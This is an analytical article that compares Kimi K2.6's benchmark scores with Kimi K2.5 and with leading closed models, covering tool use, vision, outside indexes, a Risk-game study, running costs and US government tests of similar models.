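| CharXiv | 80.4 → 86.7 (+6.3) | 82.8\* → 90.0\* (+7.2) | 69.1 → 84.7 (+15.6) | 80.2\* → 89.9\* (+9.7) |
| MathVision | 87.4 → 93.2 (+5.8) | 92.0\* → 96.1\* (+4.1) | 71.2\* → 84.6\* (+13.4) | 89.8\* → 95.7\* (+5.9) |
| BabyVision | 39.8 → 68.5 (+28.7) | 49.7 → 80.2\* (+30.5) | 14.8 → 38.4\* (+23.6) | 51.6 → 68.3\* (+16.7) |
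| V\* | 96.9 with Python | 98.4\* with Python | 86.4\* with Python | 96.9\* with Python |

With Python, K2.6 beats Opus 4.6 on all five tests, by margins from 2.0 points on CharXiv to 30.1 on BabyVision. It trails GPT-5.4 on all five, by 11.7 points on BabyVision and 1.5 to 3.3 on the others. It is 0.2 points ahead of Gemini on BabyVision, level on V\* and behind on the other three. On the four tests that also have scores without Python, K2.6 again beats Opus and trails GPT-5.4 when none of the models use it.

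Python hardly changes K2.6's MMMU-Pro score, probably because the hard part of a college-level question is usually the subject matter rather than small details in the image. On BabyVision, Python raises the score from 39.8 to 68.5. A program can often solve a simple visual puzzle by comparing pixels, so a model can get the right answer without seeing the pattern. The 39.8 is therefore the better measure of K2.6's visual perception, while the 68.5 better reflects what it can do for a user who lets it write code.

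Using Python takes more time and tokens. Moonshot allowed K2.6 up to 50 steps per question with Python and up to 65,536 tokens in each step. That is probably worthwhile for a company that needs accurate numbers from charts, where the gain is 6.3 points, but probably not for questions like those in MMMU-Pro, where it is 0.7 points.

### Does K2.6 use Python better than the others?

On Humanity's Last Exam, K2.6 recovered a larger share of its missed questions than any of the closed models. The same calculation for vision gives a different picture:

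| Share of errors that Python removed | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 3% | 5% | 13% | 14% |
| CharXiv | 32% | 42% | 50% | 49% |
| MathVision | 46% | 51% | 47% | 58% |
| BabyVision | 48% | 61% | 28% | 35% |

K2.6 has the smallest share on three of the four tests, though it nearly ties with Opus on MathVision. GPT-5.4 does better than K2.6 on all four. Gemini gained the most by this measure on MathVision and MMMU-Pro, but it gained the least from tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

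MathVision is the best of these comparisons because Moonshot ran all four models itself, with and without Python. BabyVision is the worst because Moonshot measured the closed models' scores with Python but copied their scores without it, so the gain from Python for each of those models combines two testers' results.

These results give no sign that K2.6 is especially good at using tools in general, though searching the web and measuring an image are different skills, and it could be excellent at one and ordinary at the other. The results make it more likely that K2.6's large gain on Humanity's Last Exam reflects gaps in its knowledge and how Moonshot ran the test.

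### Moonshot's runs and the official scores

Moonshot itself measured 18 of the 27 closed-model scores in the vision group. Official scores exist for only a few of the tests, but they show how much the setup affects the results.

Google DeepMind reports 80.5 for Gemini on MMMU-Pro without tools, while Moonshot measured 83.0, again scoring a competitor higher than another published table did. With Google DeepMind's number, GPT-5.4 would come first in that row and K2.6 would trail Gemini by 1.1 points instead of 3.6. But if Moonshot's setup also raised K2.6's score by 2.5 points, the 3.6-point gap is the right one.

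Anthropic measured Opus 4.6's 77.3 on MMMU-Pro with its cropping tool, not with Python as Moonshot's label says. The cropping tool can't calculate or measure anything, so K2.6's 2.8-point lead in that row is over a model with a weaker tool.

A better tool might raise a model's CharXiv score by several points. In February, Anthropic reported 68.5 for Opus 4.6 without tools and 77.4 with cropping. Moonshot's table lists 69.1 and 84.7 for the same model. The 84.7 matches the score "with tools" in the Opus 4.7 comparison that Digital Applied copied, so Anthropic seems to have tested Opus 4.6 again with a different setup. The 7.3-point rise in the score with tools is more than three times K2.6's lead of 2.0 points. That lead is about 20 questions out of 1,000, which could be due to chance.

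K2.6's other leads over Opus with Python are much larger, at 8.6 points on MathVision, 10.5 on V\* and 30.1 on BabyVision. All three come from Moonshot's own runs of Opus, and Moonshot may have tested it badly. The MathVision result looks odd because Moonshot measured 77.1 for Opus 4.5 in January but only 71.2 for the newer Opus 4.6. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 beat Opus 4.5 on MMMU-Pro, CharXiv and FigQA.

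A bad setup probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even if Opus scored 77.1 on MathVision without Python, it would trail K2.6 by 10.3 points. Opus also has by far the lowest BabyVision score without Python, 14.8, which Moonshot copied rather than measured itself. GPT-5.4 beat K2.6 in all six vision rows where Moonshot tested it, so Moonshot's setup doesn't seem to lower closed models' scores in general.

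Moonshot doesn't state which image setting it used for GPT-5.4. OpenAI offers an "original" setting that allows images of up to 10.24 million pixels, four times as many as "high", and says early testers saw strong gains in image understanding with "original" or "high". If Moonshot used a lower setting than GPT-5.4 supports, K2.6 may be further behind GPT-5.4 on vision than the table shows.

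## Gains over Kimi K2.5

Kimi K2.6 scores higher than K2.5 on all 33 rows of Moonshot's table, by 0.6 to 28.0 points. K2.5 is the cleanest comparison in the table because Moonshot built both models on the same architecture, released them twelve weeks apart, on 27 January and 20 April 2026, and tested them in largely the same way. The closed models' scores came from several companies' harnesses.

### Which scores Moonshot carried over

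Nineteen of K2.5's 33 scores exactly match those in Moonshot's February technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, so Moonshot almost certainly copied them from there. The other 14 aren't in that report, and Moonshot doesn't explain where they come from. Four of the five largest gains are measured against those 14 scores.

Both models had the same system prompts, the same context window and the same token limit on the reasoning tests. But some settings changed between the carried-over scores and K2.6's:

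| Rows | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Thinking off, 5 runs | Thinking on and preserved, 10 runs |
| Three SWE-Bench tests | Thinking off, 5 runs | Thinking on, 10 runs |
| WideSearch | Fails a task that outgrows the context window | Deletes older tool messages and continues |
| Vision without Python | About 64,000 tokens per answer | 98,304 tokens per answer |

The footnotes to Moonshot's release post state that both models ran with thinking on. This contradicts the technical report for the four coding rows, where K2.5 ran with thinking off. Moonshot turned it off on Terminal-Bench because K2.5's context management in thinking mode didn't work with Terminus-2. Some of the 15.9-point gain on that benchmark may therefore come from K2.6 running with thinking on. The SWE-Bench comparisons are fairer because K2.5 did best on those tests with thinking off.

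The WideSearch gain of 8.1 points is also doubtful. On BrowseComp, a harness rule that discards old tool messages raised K2.5's score from 60.6 to 74.9. That 14.3-point increase is larger than K2.6's 8.3-point lead over K2.5 when both use the rule. DeepSearchQA is a safer guide to progress in search because neither model had any context management there. K2.6's accuracy on it was 5.9 points higher than K2.5's.

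### The gains in order

The fourth column gives the gain in points. The fifth gives that gain as a share of the points K2.5 missed, because a model that already scores 95 can gain at most five.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 | Gain | Share of missed points | K2.5 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, with Python | 40.5 | 68.5 | 28.0 | 47% | New |
| MCPMark | 29.5 | 55.9 | 26.4 | 37% | New |
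| Toolathlon | 27.8 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 31% | New |
| APEX-Agents | 11.5 | 27.9 | 16.4 | 19% | New |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 50.8 | 66.7 | 15.9 | 32% | Carried over |
| Claw Eval (pass^3) | 52.3 | 62.3 | 10.0 | 21% | New |
| V\*, with Python | 86.9 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 76% | New |
| OSWorld-Verified | 63.3 | 73.1 | 9.8 | 27% | Carried over |
| BrowseComp | 74.9 | 83.2 | 8.3 | 33% | Carried over |
| MathVision, with Python | 85.0 | 93.2 | 8.2 | 55% | New |
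| WideSearch (item F1) | 72.7 | 80.8 | 8.1 | 30% | Carried over |
| CharXiv, with Python | 78.7 | 86.7 | 8.0 | 38% | New |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50.7 | 58.6 | 7.9 | 16% | Carried over |
| BrowseComp, agent swarm | 78.4 | 86.3 | 7.9 | 37% | Carried over |
| DeepSearchQA (accuracy) | 77.1 | 83.0 | 5.9 | 26% | Carried over |
| OJBench (Python) | 54.7 | 60.6 | 5.9 | 13% | New |
| HMMT, February 2026 | 87.1 | 92.7 | 5.6 | 43% | New |
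| Claw Eval (pass@3) | 75.4 | 80.9 | 5.5 | 22% | New |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 30.1 | 34.7 | 4.6 | 7% | Carried over |
| LiveCodeBench (v6) | 85.0 | 89.6 | 4.6 | 31% | Carried over |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 81.8 | 86.0 | 4.2 | 23% | Carried over |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 50.2 | 54.0 | 3.8 | 8% | Carried over |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.0 | 76.7 | 3.7 | 14% | Carried over |
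| DeepSearchQA (F1) | 89.0 | 92.5 | 3.5 | 32% | New |
| SciCode | 48.7 | 52.2 | 3.5 | 7% | Carried over |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.8 | 80.2 | 3.4 | 15% | Carried over |
| BabyVision | 36.5 | 39.8 | 3.3 | 5% | Carried over |
| MathVision | 84.2 | 87.4 | 3.2 | 20% | Carried over |
| CharXiv | 77.5 | 80.4 | 2.9 | 13% | Carried over |
| GPQA-Diamond | 87.6 | 90.5 | 2.9 | 23% | Carried over |
| MMMU-Pro, with Python | 77.7 | 80.1 | 2.4 | 11% | New |
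| MMMU-Pro | 78.5 | 79.4 | 0.9 | 4% | Carried over |
| AIME 2026 | 95.8 | 96.4 | 0.6 | 14% | New |

K2.6's 14 largest gains over K2.5 are all on tests where the model uses tools or operates software. The largest gain on a test without tools is 5.9 points, on OJBench. On average, K2.6 gained about 11 points on the agentic tests and on vision with Python, 6 on coding, 4 on reasoning and 3 on vision without Python.

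The gains on MCPMark, Toolathlon and APEX-Agents are each more than three standard errors, too large to be explained by chance. The Terminal-Bench gain is less certain, at 14 more tasks solved, or 2.2 standard errors. The small gains at the bottom of the table are even less certain. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, K2.6 answered about six more of the 198 questions correctly than K2.5.

K2.6 made 43% fewer errors than K2.5 on HMMT, so its improvement in mathematics looks larger when measured by error reduction than by raw score gains. It made little progress by either measure on Humanity's Last Exam, MMMU-Pro and unaided BabyVision.

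Humanity's Last Exam is also an exception to the pattern. K2.6 gained slightly less there with tools (3.8 points) than without them (4.6 points), so better tool use may not explain any of its progress on that test.

### Why long tasks improved most

A small improvement per step adds up over a long job. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one failed step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 93.8% of the time finishes 27.8% of such tasks, which is K2.5's score on Toolathlon. Raising the success rate per step to 96.6% is enough to reach K2.6's score of 50.0%. In real tasks, models can often notice a mistake and recover, but the example shows how K2.6 could be only moderately better at each step and still nearly double K2.5's score.

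The SWE-Bench results fit this explanation. K2.6 gained 7.9 points on Pro, which has the larger tasks, and less than four points on each of the other two tests. The Claw Eval results also fit, because K2.6 solved more tasks and solved them more consistently. K2.5 solved about 150 of the 199 tasks at least once in three attempts, and 69% of those every time. K2.6 solved 161 at least once, and 77% of those every time.

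K2.5 also scored low on Toolathlon, where the open-weight MiniMax M2.1 had already reached 40.7 by March. Some of K2.6's gain on that test was therefore catching up with other open models.

The agent swarm added 3.1 points to K2.6's BrowseComp score, slightly less than the 3.5 it added to K2.5's, even though Moonshot tripled the maximum number of sub-agents for K2.6.

### Learning to use Python on images

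The contrast between tools and no tools is sharpest in vision. The table shows how many points Python added to each model's score.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| CharXiv | +1.2 | +6.3 |
| MathVision | +0.8 | +5.8 |
| BabyVision | +4.0 | +28.7 |

Without Python, K2.6 scores only 3.3 points higher than K2.5 on BabyVision's puzzles, despite a higher token limit. Its vision doesn't seem much better, but writing code to analyze images helps it far more than it helped K2.5.

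K2.5 could already use Python to analyze images. *Kimi K2.5* shows the model solving a maze from a picture. It converts the image to black and white so that code can distinguish walls from corridors, estimates the start and end points visually, and runs a standard search for the shortest path. In another example, it calculates the shares of a pie chart by counting the pixels of each color. Yet Python hardly raised its benchmark scores, so K2.5 probably used such methods unreliably or on the wrong questions.

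The limits on Python use could explain some of the difference. K2.6 had up to 50 steps per question. Moonshot doesn't specify K2.5's limit on these tests, but on ZeroBench, another vision benchmark, K2.5 had 30 steps and less than half as many tokens per step.

The BabyVision gain might also overstate K2.6's general progress. Moonshot trained K2.5 partly on artificial visual puzzles, and if it added more of them for K2.6, the model would have practiced on tasks similar to the test. The gains of about eight points on CharXiv and MathVision with Python are a better guide to how much K2.6 has improved at analyzing charts and diagrams.

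### What Moonshot has disclosed about the training

Moonshot hasn't revealed how K2.6's training data or methods differ from K2.5's, as *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs* reports. NVIDIA's page for the model lists the training data as "Undisclosed", and its link to a K2.6 technical report opens the K2.5 report.

According to the K2.5 report, Moonshot trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images, starting from an earlier model, Kimi K2. It then fine-tuned K2.5 on text-only example answers. Adding hand-designed examples of work with images had made the model generalize worse, so K2.5 learned to handle images through Python code instead. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and rewards reinforce the successful attempts. Scores on four vision benchmarks kept improving as Moonshot used more computing power in this stage.

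Judging from the scores, K2.6's gains probably come from more reinforcement learning of the same kind, especially on long tasks with tools. More pretraining, which teaches a model most of its facts, should have raised the knowledge scores further. Moonshot may also have fixed a specific fault, such as the repetitive loops that hurt K2 Thinking on APEX-Agents, which would improve results on long tasks without adding to the model's knowledge.

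The choice of benchmarks limits this inference. Moonshot dropped many tests that were in the K2.5 report, including all six video tests and SimpleQA Verified, which tests factual recall. The table therefore can't show whether K2.6 improved or got worse on those tests.

### Measurements by Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis tested both models itself, so its results don't depend on Moonshot's harness or choice of tests. The K2.5 figures come from its January post and its *Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, and the K2.6 figures come from its April post.

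| Measurement | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, combining ten tests | 47 | 54 |
| GDPval-AA, a rating for office work | 1309 | 1520 |
| Hallucination rate | 65% | 39% |
| AA-Omniscience Index, for knowledge | −11 | 6 |
| Reasoning tokens used for the Intelligence Index | 82 million | 160 million |

GDPval-AA tests models on tasks such as preparing presentations and analyses with tools. It rates them using Elo, the rating system used in chess. K2.6's 211-point lead over K2.5 means its work should beat K2.5's about 77% of the time. This supports Moonshot's claim of a large improvement on long tasks that use tools.

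The hallucination rate is the share of questions not answered correctly on which a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The rate can fall without any gain in knowledge, and that seems to be what happened. If the knowledge index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as the negative score for K2.5 suggests, both models answered about a third of the questions correctly, while wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions for K2.5 to about 27% for K2.6. K2.6 declined to answer much more often but showed no gain in knowledge, which again points to a change in the later stages of training.

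### How much is longer thinking?

K2.6 used almost twice as many reasoning tokens as K2.5 on the same set of tests. Longer reasoning usually improves a model's results, so it may account for some of the gain.

Moonshot trained K2.5 to be brief, using a method its technical report calls Toggle, which alternates between two kinds of training round. In one, the model can write up to the normal maximum. In the other, if the model already solves a problem often enough, a correct answer earns a reward only if it stays within a token budget, set from the lengths of the model's earlier correct answers. On K2 Thinking, Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% with little effect on scores. Moonshot may have relaxed the pressure to be brief for K2.6, though it hasn't said so.

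K2.6 also appears to beat K2.5 with thinking off, which is the best evidence that it improved for other reasons. Design for Online lists Artificial Analysis index scores of 43 for K2.6 (in *MoonshotAI*) and 37.3 for K2.5. The site doesn't state the mode, but thinking was probably off, because it gives K2.6 only 78.8% on GPQA-Diamond, almost 12 points below Moonshot's figure. If so, K2.6 gained about six points without thinking and seven with it.

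Scores from a later version of the index also suggest a gain. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6 (Non-reasoning)の知能、性能、料金の分析* estimates a score of 24 for K2.6 with thinking off. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Kimi K2.5 (Reasoning)* gives 23 for K2.5 with thinking on. If both pages use the same version of the index, K2.6 without thinking is about as good as K2.5 with it. This comparison relies on an estimate and the earlier one is second-hand, so both are rough.

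Moonshot's other models also improved without longer thinking. K2.5 beat K2 Thinking on all seven reasoning tests in the technical report and wrote shorter answers on six of them. In June, Moonshot released K2.7-Code, a coding model built on K2.6 with the same architecture. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, K2.7-Code used about 30% fewer thinking tokens than K2.6 and beat it on all six benchmarks that Moonshot published, scoring 81.1 to K2.6's 72.8 on a verified version of MCPMark. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than K2.6 on the Intelligence Index. However, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so its size could explain its better results.

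Some of the extra tokens may also result from better performance. A model that keeps working on a long task instead of stopping early takes more steps, and it reasons at each one.

Longer thinking therefore probably explains a minority of the gains, and any large effect is most likely on Terminal-Bench. A firmer answer would require running both models with the same token budget.

K2.6 not only uses more tokens but also charges more for them, at $4.00 per million output tokens, up from $3.00 for K2.5. At those prices, the reasoning tokens for the Intelligence Index would cost about $246 with K2.5 and $640 with K2.6, or 2.6 times as much. The extra cost is easier to justify for long jobs with tools, where K2.6 often succeeds and K2.5 fails, than for short factual questions, where K2.6 mainly makes fewer wrong guesses.

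## What outside testers measured

K2.6 scored 54 on the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, which also measured the change from K2.5 to K2.6. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. Artificial Analysis has no model of its own to promote, and it chose its tests before K2.6 existed.

### Two indexes that disagree about Opus 4.6

The index is a weighted average of ten tests, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists. Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA-Diamond and SciCode are also in Moonshot's table. The other seven cover research physics (CritPt), harder command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench Hard), office work (GDPval-AA), factual knowledge (AA-Omniscience), long documents, instruction following and telecom customer service.

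Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compares the three best open-weight models of late April (K2.6, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with the leading closed ones. For three of the tests, it gives only the range of the open-weight models' scores. The Opus 4.6 scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6* (2026).

| Test | K2.6 and the two other open models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
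|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34–36 | – | 45 | 44 |
| CritPt | 4–12 | 13 | – | 27 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 43–46 | 46 | 54 | 61 |
| AA-Omniscience Index | 6 (K2.6 alone) | – | 33 | 20 |

Artificial Analysis got nearly the same scores on Humanity's Last Exam without tools (first row) as Moonshot, which reports 34.7 for K2.6 and 44.4 for Gemini. K2.6 also has a large deficit in factual knowledge, which fits the earlier explanation of why it gains so much from web search.

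K2.6's one-point lead over Opus 4.6 on an average of ten tests is too small to rank the two models. Some of the lead may come from the customer service test, on which Artificial Analysis gives K2.6 96%. It can't come from CritPt or Terminal-Bench Hard, where Opus does at least as well.

Another combined measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, puts K2.6 clearly last of the four:

| Index | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
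|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 54 | 57 | 53 | 57 |
| Epoch AI | 151.4 | 156.2 | 155.6 | 155.1 |
| Epoch AI's confidence interval | 148.6–158.0 | 153.7–163.8 | 152.3–163.1 | 152.5–163.0 |

K2.6 ranks last, but its interval contains all three closed models' scores, so its position could be due to chance. However, every interval extends about three points below the score and seven or eight above it, which suggests that much of the uncertainty comes from the scale as a whole and affects all the models together. If so, the order is more reliable than the overlap implies.

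Older closed models help show how large these gaps are. On Epoch AI's index, K2.6 falls between GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025), which were eight and four months old when Moonshot released K2.6. On the Artificial Analysis index, K2.6 ties with GPT-5.3-Codex, which was less than three months old at the time.

K2.6 fell further behind GPT-5.5, from six points to 12, when Artificial Analysis revised its index. In April, K2.6 scored 54 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. In version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in June, they scored 43 and 55. Neither model had changed, so K2.6's closeness to the leaders in April depended partly on which tests the index contained, as it does in Moonshot's own table.

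Both indexes support the "Open-source SOTA" claim on K2.6's launch page, at least for launch day. K2.6 ranked highest among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, and it scored slightly higher than GLM-5.1 on Epoch AI's index, 151.4 to 150.7.

K2.6's lead among open models didn't extend to office work. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026) gives K2.6 a GDPval-AA rating of 1484, below DeepSeek V4 Pro (1554), GLM-5.1 (1535) and MiniMax-M2.7 (1514). Four days earlier, K2.6's rating was 1520. Elo ratings depend on the opponents, so the arrival of new models may explain the drop, and a 30-point difference is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

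### Blind votes and slow answers

People preferred K2.6's web pages nearly as often as Claude's. On Code Arena WebDev, a leaderboard run by Arena.ai, voters see work from two unnamed models and choose the better one. According to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*, K2.6 ranked sixth of 67 models on 26 April with a rating of 1,529. Opus 4.6 had 1,548 and Opus 4.7 had 1,565. If these ratings work like chess ratings, voters would choose Opus 4.6 over K2.6 about 53% of the time and Opus 4.7 over K2.6 about 55%.

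That is K2.6's most favorable outside result on coding, though it covers a narrow kind of work. Voters can see whether a page looks good and responds to clicks, but they are much less likely to notice security holes or code that will be hard to maintain.

K2.6 does worse when there is a deadline. In the Terminal-Bench study, Buchanan and colleagues sorted each attempt into passes, wrong answers and timeouts. With Terminus-2, timeouts were the main outcome for four models: K2.6 and three small models (GPT-5.4 mini, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 9B). The host and temperature setting described earlier may partly explain K2.6's timeouts.

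With thinking on, K2.6 is slow to start answering on Moonshot's own service. Artificial Analysis measured 98 seconds before the first word of an answer, compared with a median of 16 seconds for open-weight models of similar size. With thinking off, K2.6 took six seconds. The 98-second delay hardly matters in a job that runs overnight, but a person waiting for a reply would notice it.

### Thirty-two games of Risk

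K2.6's worst result in outside testing came from the board game Risk, in which players place troops on a map and try to conquer one another's territories. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, Ekne (2026) had K2.6 play against Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. Of these three opponents, only Gemini 3.1 Pro is also in Moonshot's table.

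On each turn, a model had 90 seconds to write a plan and another 90 to carry it out. It could trade in cards, place troops (within 15 seconds), make a series of attacks and then move troops to defend its borders. The software showed each model its legal moves. A player won by controlling 65% of the territories. The models rotated seats so that none always moved first.

In a second tournament, the models only wrote the plans, and a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, carried them all out. GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.1.

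| Player | Wins, planning and playing | Wins, planning only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI model | 6 (GPT-5.1) | 8 (GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 6 |

Gemini's lead in the first tournament is far too large to be luck, but the order of the other three could easily be. They won 6, 4 and 2 games, and three equally good players would split 12 wins at least that unevenly about 42% of the time. Gemini's advantage disappeared in the second tournament, where Ekne found the results consistent with four equally good planners.

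Ekne then compared K2.6 with three older models, running 16 games against each. Every game had two copies of K2.6 playing two copies of the opponent. Ekne judged K2.6 to be close to GPT-4.1, somewhat below Gemini 2.5 Pro and competitive with Claude Sonnet 4. All three date from the first half of 2025. Ekne concludes that benchmark scores can greatly overstate how well a model works in practice, but warns against reading the result as an exact lag in months.

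Sixteen games can't support a precise placement. Two equal teams would finish 10–6 or further apart about 45% of the time.

The comparison with GPT-4.1 also suggests that the game measures something quite different from general ability, because GPT-4.1 scores almost 14 points below K2.6 on Epoch AI's index. If two wins in 32 games show that K2.6's benchmark scores are inflated, four wins show nearly the same for Opus 4.7, which was Anthropic's best public model at the time. In Ekne's separate tests of OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 beat newer ones.

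The 90-second time limit may explain much of this, since a model that needs 98 seconds to begin an answer can't write a plan in time. Ekne doesn't specify how much K2.6 was allowed to think, so K2.6 either thought less than in Moonshot's tests or risked running out of time.

Another apparent weakness in the game records is that K2.6 rarely mentioned the winning condition. It did so in 1.4% of its plans, compared with 58.5% for Gemini, 3.1% for Opus 4.7 and 0.4% for GPT-5.1. K2.6 was reasonably good at taking territory. When it began a turn in the middle of the game, with 10 to 19 territories, it gained 4.5 more on average, less than Gemini's 5.4 but more than GPT-5.1 or Opus. It may have lost partly because it kept conquering without working towards the 65% needed to win. Adding a reminder of the goal to each turn's instructions would be an easy way to test this.

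Ekne's study covers one game, one style of prompt and one set of time limits. It is relevant to a company that wants a model to make quick, repeated decisions, but it provides little evidence of how well K2.6 can program or do research when given hours to work.

### The bill for the same tests

K2.6 is much cheaper per token than GPT-5.4 but uses more tokens. Its reasoning tokens on the ten-part index cost about $640. GPT-5.4 used about 110 million tokens, which cost about $1,650 at $15 per million.

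This leaves out the text the models read and the answers they wrote after reasoning. Artificial Analysis publishes the full cost of running the index:

| Model | Index score | Tokens written, in millions | Cost of the whole index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 160 (reasoning only) | $948 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 110 (reasoning only) | $2,950 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 58 | $2,486 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | – | $892 |
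| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | – | $4,811 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 190 | $1,071 |

The GPT-5.4 and Gemini costs are from *GPT-5.4's Higher Performance, Higher Price*. The article attributes the $2,950 to GPT-5.4 Pro, but this must be a mistake, because Pro costs $180 per million output tokens and 110 million would cost $19,800. The figure is also close to the roughly $2,800 for standard GPT-5.4 implied by Artificial Analysis (2026), which reports that GPT-5.5 costs 30% less to run than Opus 4.7 and about 20% more than GPT-5.4.

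K2.6 therefore costs about a third as much as GPT-5.4 and 38% as much as Opus 4.6. Anthropic charges more than six times as much per output token, but K2.6 writes nearly three times as many tokens, so the saving over Opus is smaller than the difference in token prices. The Opus figure also doesn't include Anthropic's discount for text that its service has recently processed, so a customer might pay less for Opus.

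Gemini 3.1 Pro scores three points higher than K2.6 on the index and costs 6% less to run. *GPT-5.4's Higher Performance, Higher Price* reports that GPT-5.4 needs twice as many tokens as Gemini, so Gemini probably used only about 55 million. Based on these results, a company willing to use a closed model would have no reason to choose K2.6 over Gemini. The reason to choose K2.6 would have to be its open weights, or a task where it does better than its index score suggests.

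A K2.6 run costs about a third as much as a GPT-5.4 run, so a customer could make up for some failures by running K2.6 three times and keeping the best result. As with pass@3, this works only if someone can tell which result is best.

K2.6's price advantage over other open models didn't last either. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek soon cut the price of V4 Pro by 75%, and the cost of running the index on it fell to $268. That is less than a third of the $948 it cost to run the index on K2.6, which scored two points higher.

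### US government tests of similar models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests Chinese models partly on tasks it keeps secret. CAISI says it has tested K2 Thinking, an older Moonshot model, but the two evaluations described here are of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, not K2.6. They are relevant because, like K2.6, both models are open-weight, come from Chinese companies and have public benchmark scores close to those of the closed models.

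CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old, than to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, though DeepSeek's own report presented it as about as capable as those two. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's secret coding test. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding.

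In that test, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. The score is the share of hidden tests that the new version passes. The table shows PortBench scores beside some of the other results, in percent.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (secret coding test) | 44 | 42 | 60 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, partly secret) | 46 | – | 63 |
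| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 32 | 39 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74 | 75 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 99 | 92 |

The Chinese models match or beat Opus 4.6 on well-known science and mathematics tests and trail it by about five points on SWE-Bench Verified. On PortBench, which is not public, they trail by 16 to 18 points. Their makers may have trained them on material resembling the public tests, or test answers may have leaked into the training data. But this can't fully explain the gaps, because DeepSeek trails by 14 points on CTF-Archive, which is public. The Chinese models may also be weaker at long tasks.

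To combine the tests, CAISI uses a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results. The chance that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus should succeed about 76% of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

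CAISI runs every model in the same plain harness with a fixed token budget, and it acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'. This setup could lower a model's score more than its rivals' scores if the model needs many tokens or was trained for a different harness.

The total also depends on how CAISI weights the subjects. Abstract reasoning counts as much as mathematics, although it rests on one current benchmark and mathematics on three. DeepSeek did badly in abstract reasoning and well in mathematics, so giving mathematics more weight relative to abstract reasoning would shorten the eight-month lag. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, so they cannot check it for faulty tests like those found in SWE-Bench Pro. CAISI is also part of the US government, which regards China as a rival in AI.

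As precautions, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, ran the open models on its own servers with the makers' recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. Epoch AI's index, which uses a different set of tests, is consistent with CAISI's results. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.7 against 150.0 for GPT-5, and GLM-5.2 at 152.7 against 153.8 for GPT-5.2.

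K2.6 scored 151.4 on that index, between the two Chinese models. A reasonable guess is that it would also trail Opus 4.6 on PortBench, perhaps by a wide margin. A company could test this cheaply by having both models port one of its own unpublished programs.

### How quickly the comparison aged

Moonshot's table was out of date after three days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April. By the end of the month, MiMo V2.5 Pro had tied K2.6 as the best open-weight model, and in June K2.6 was a point behind both DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3 on the revised index.

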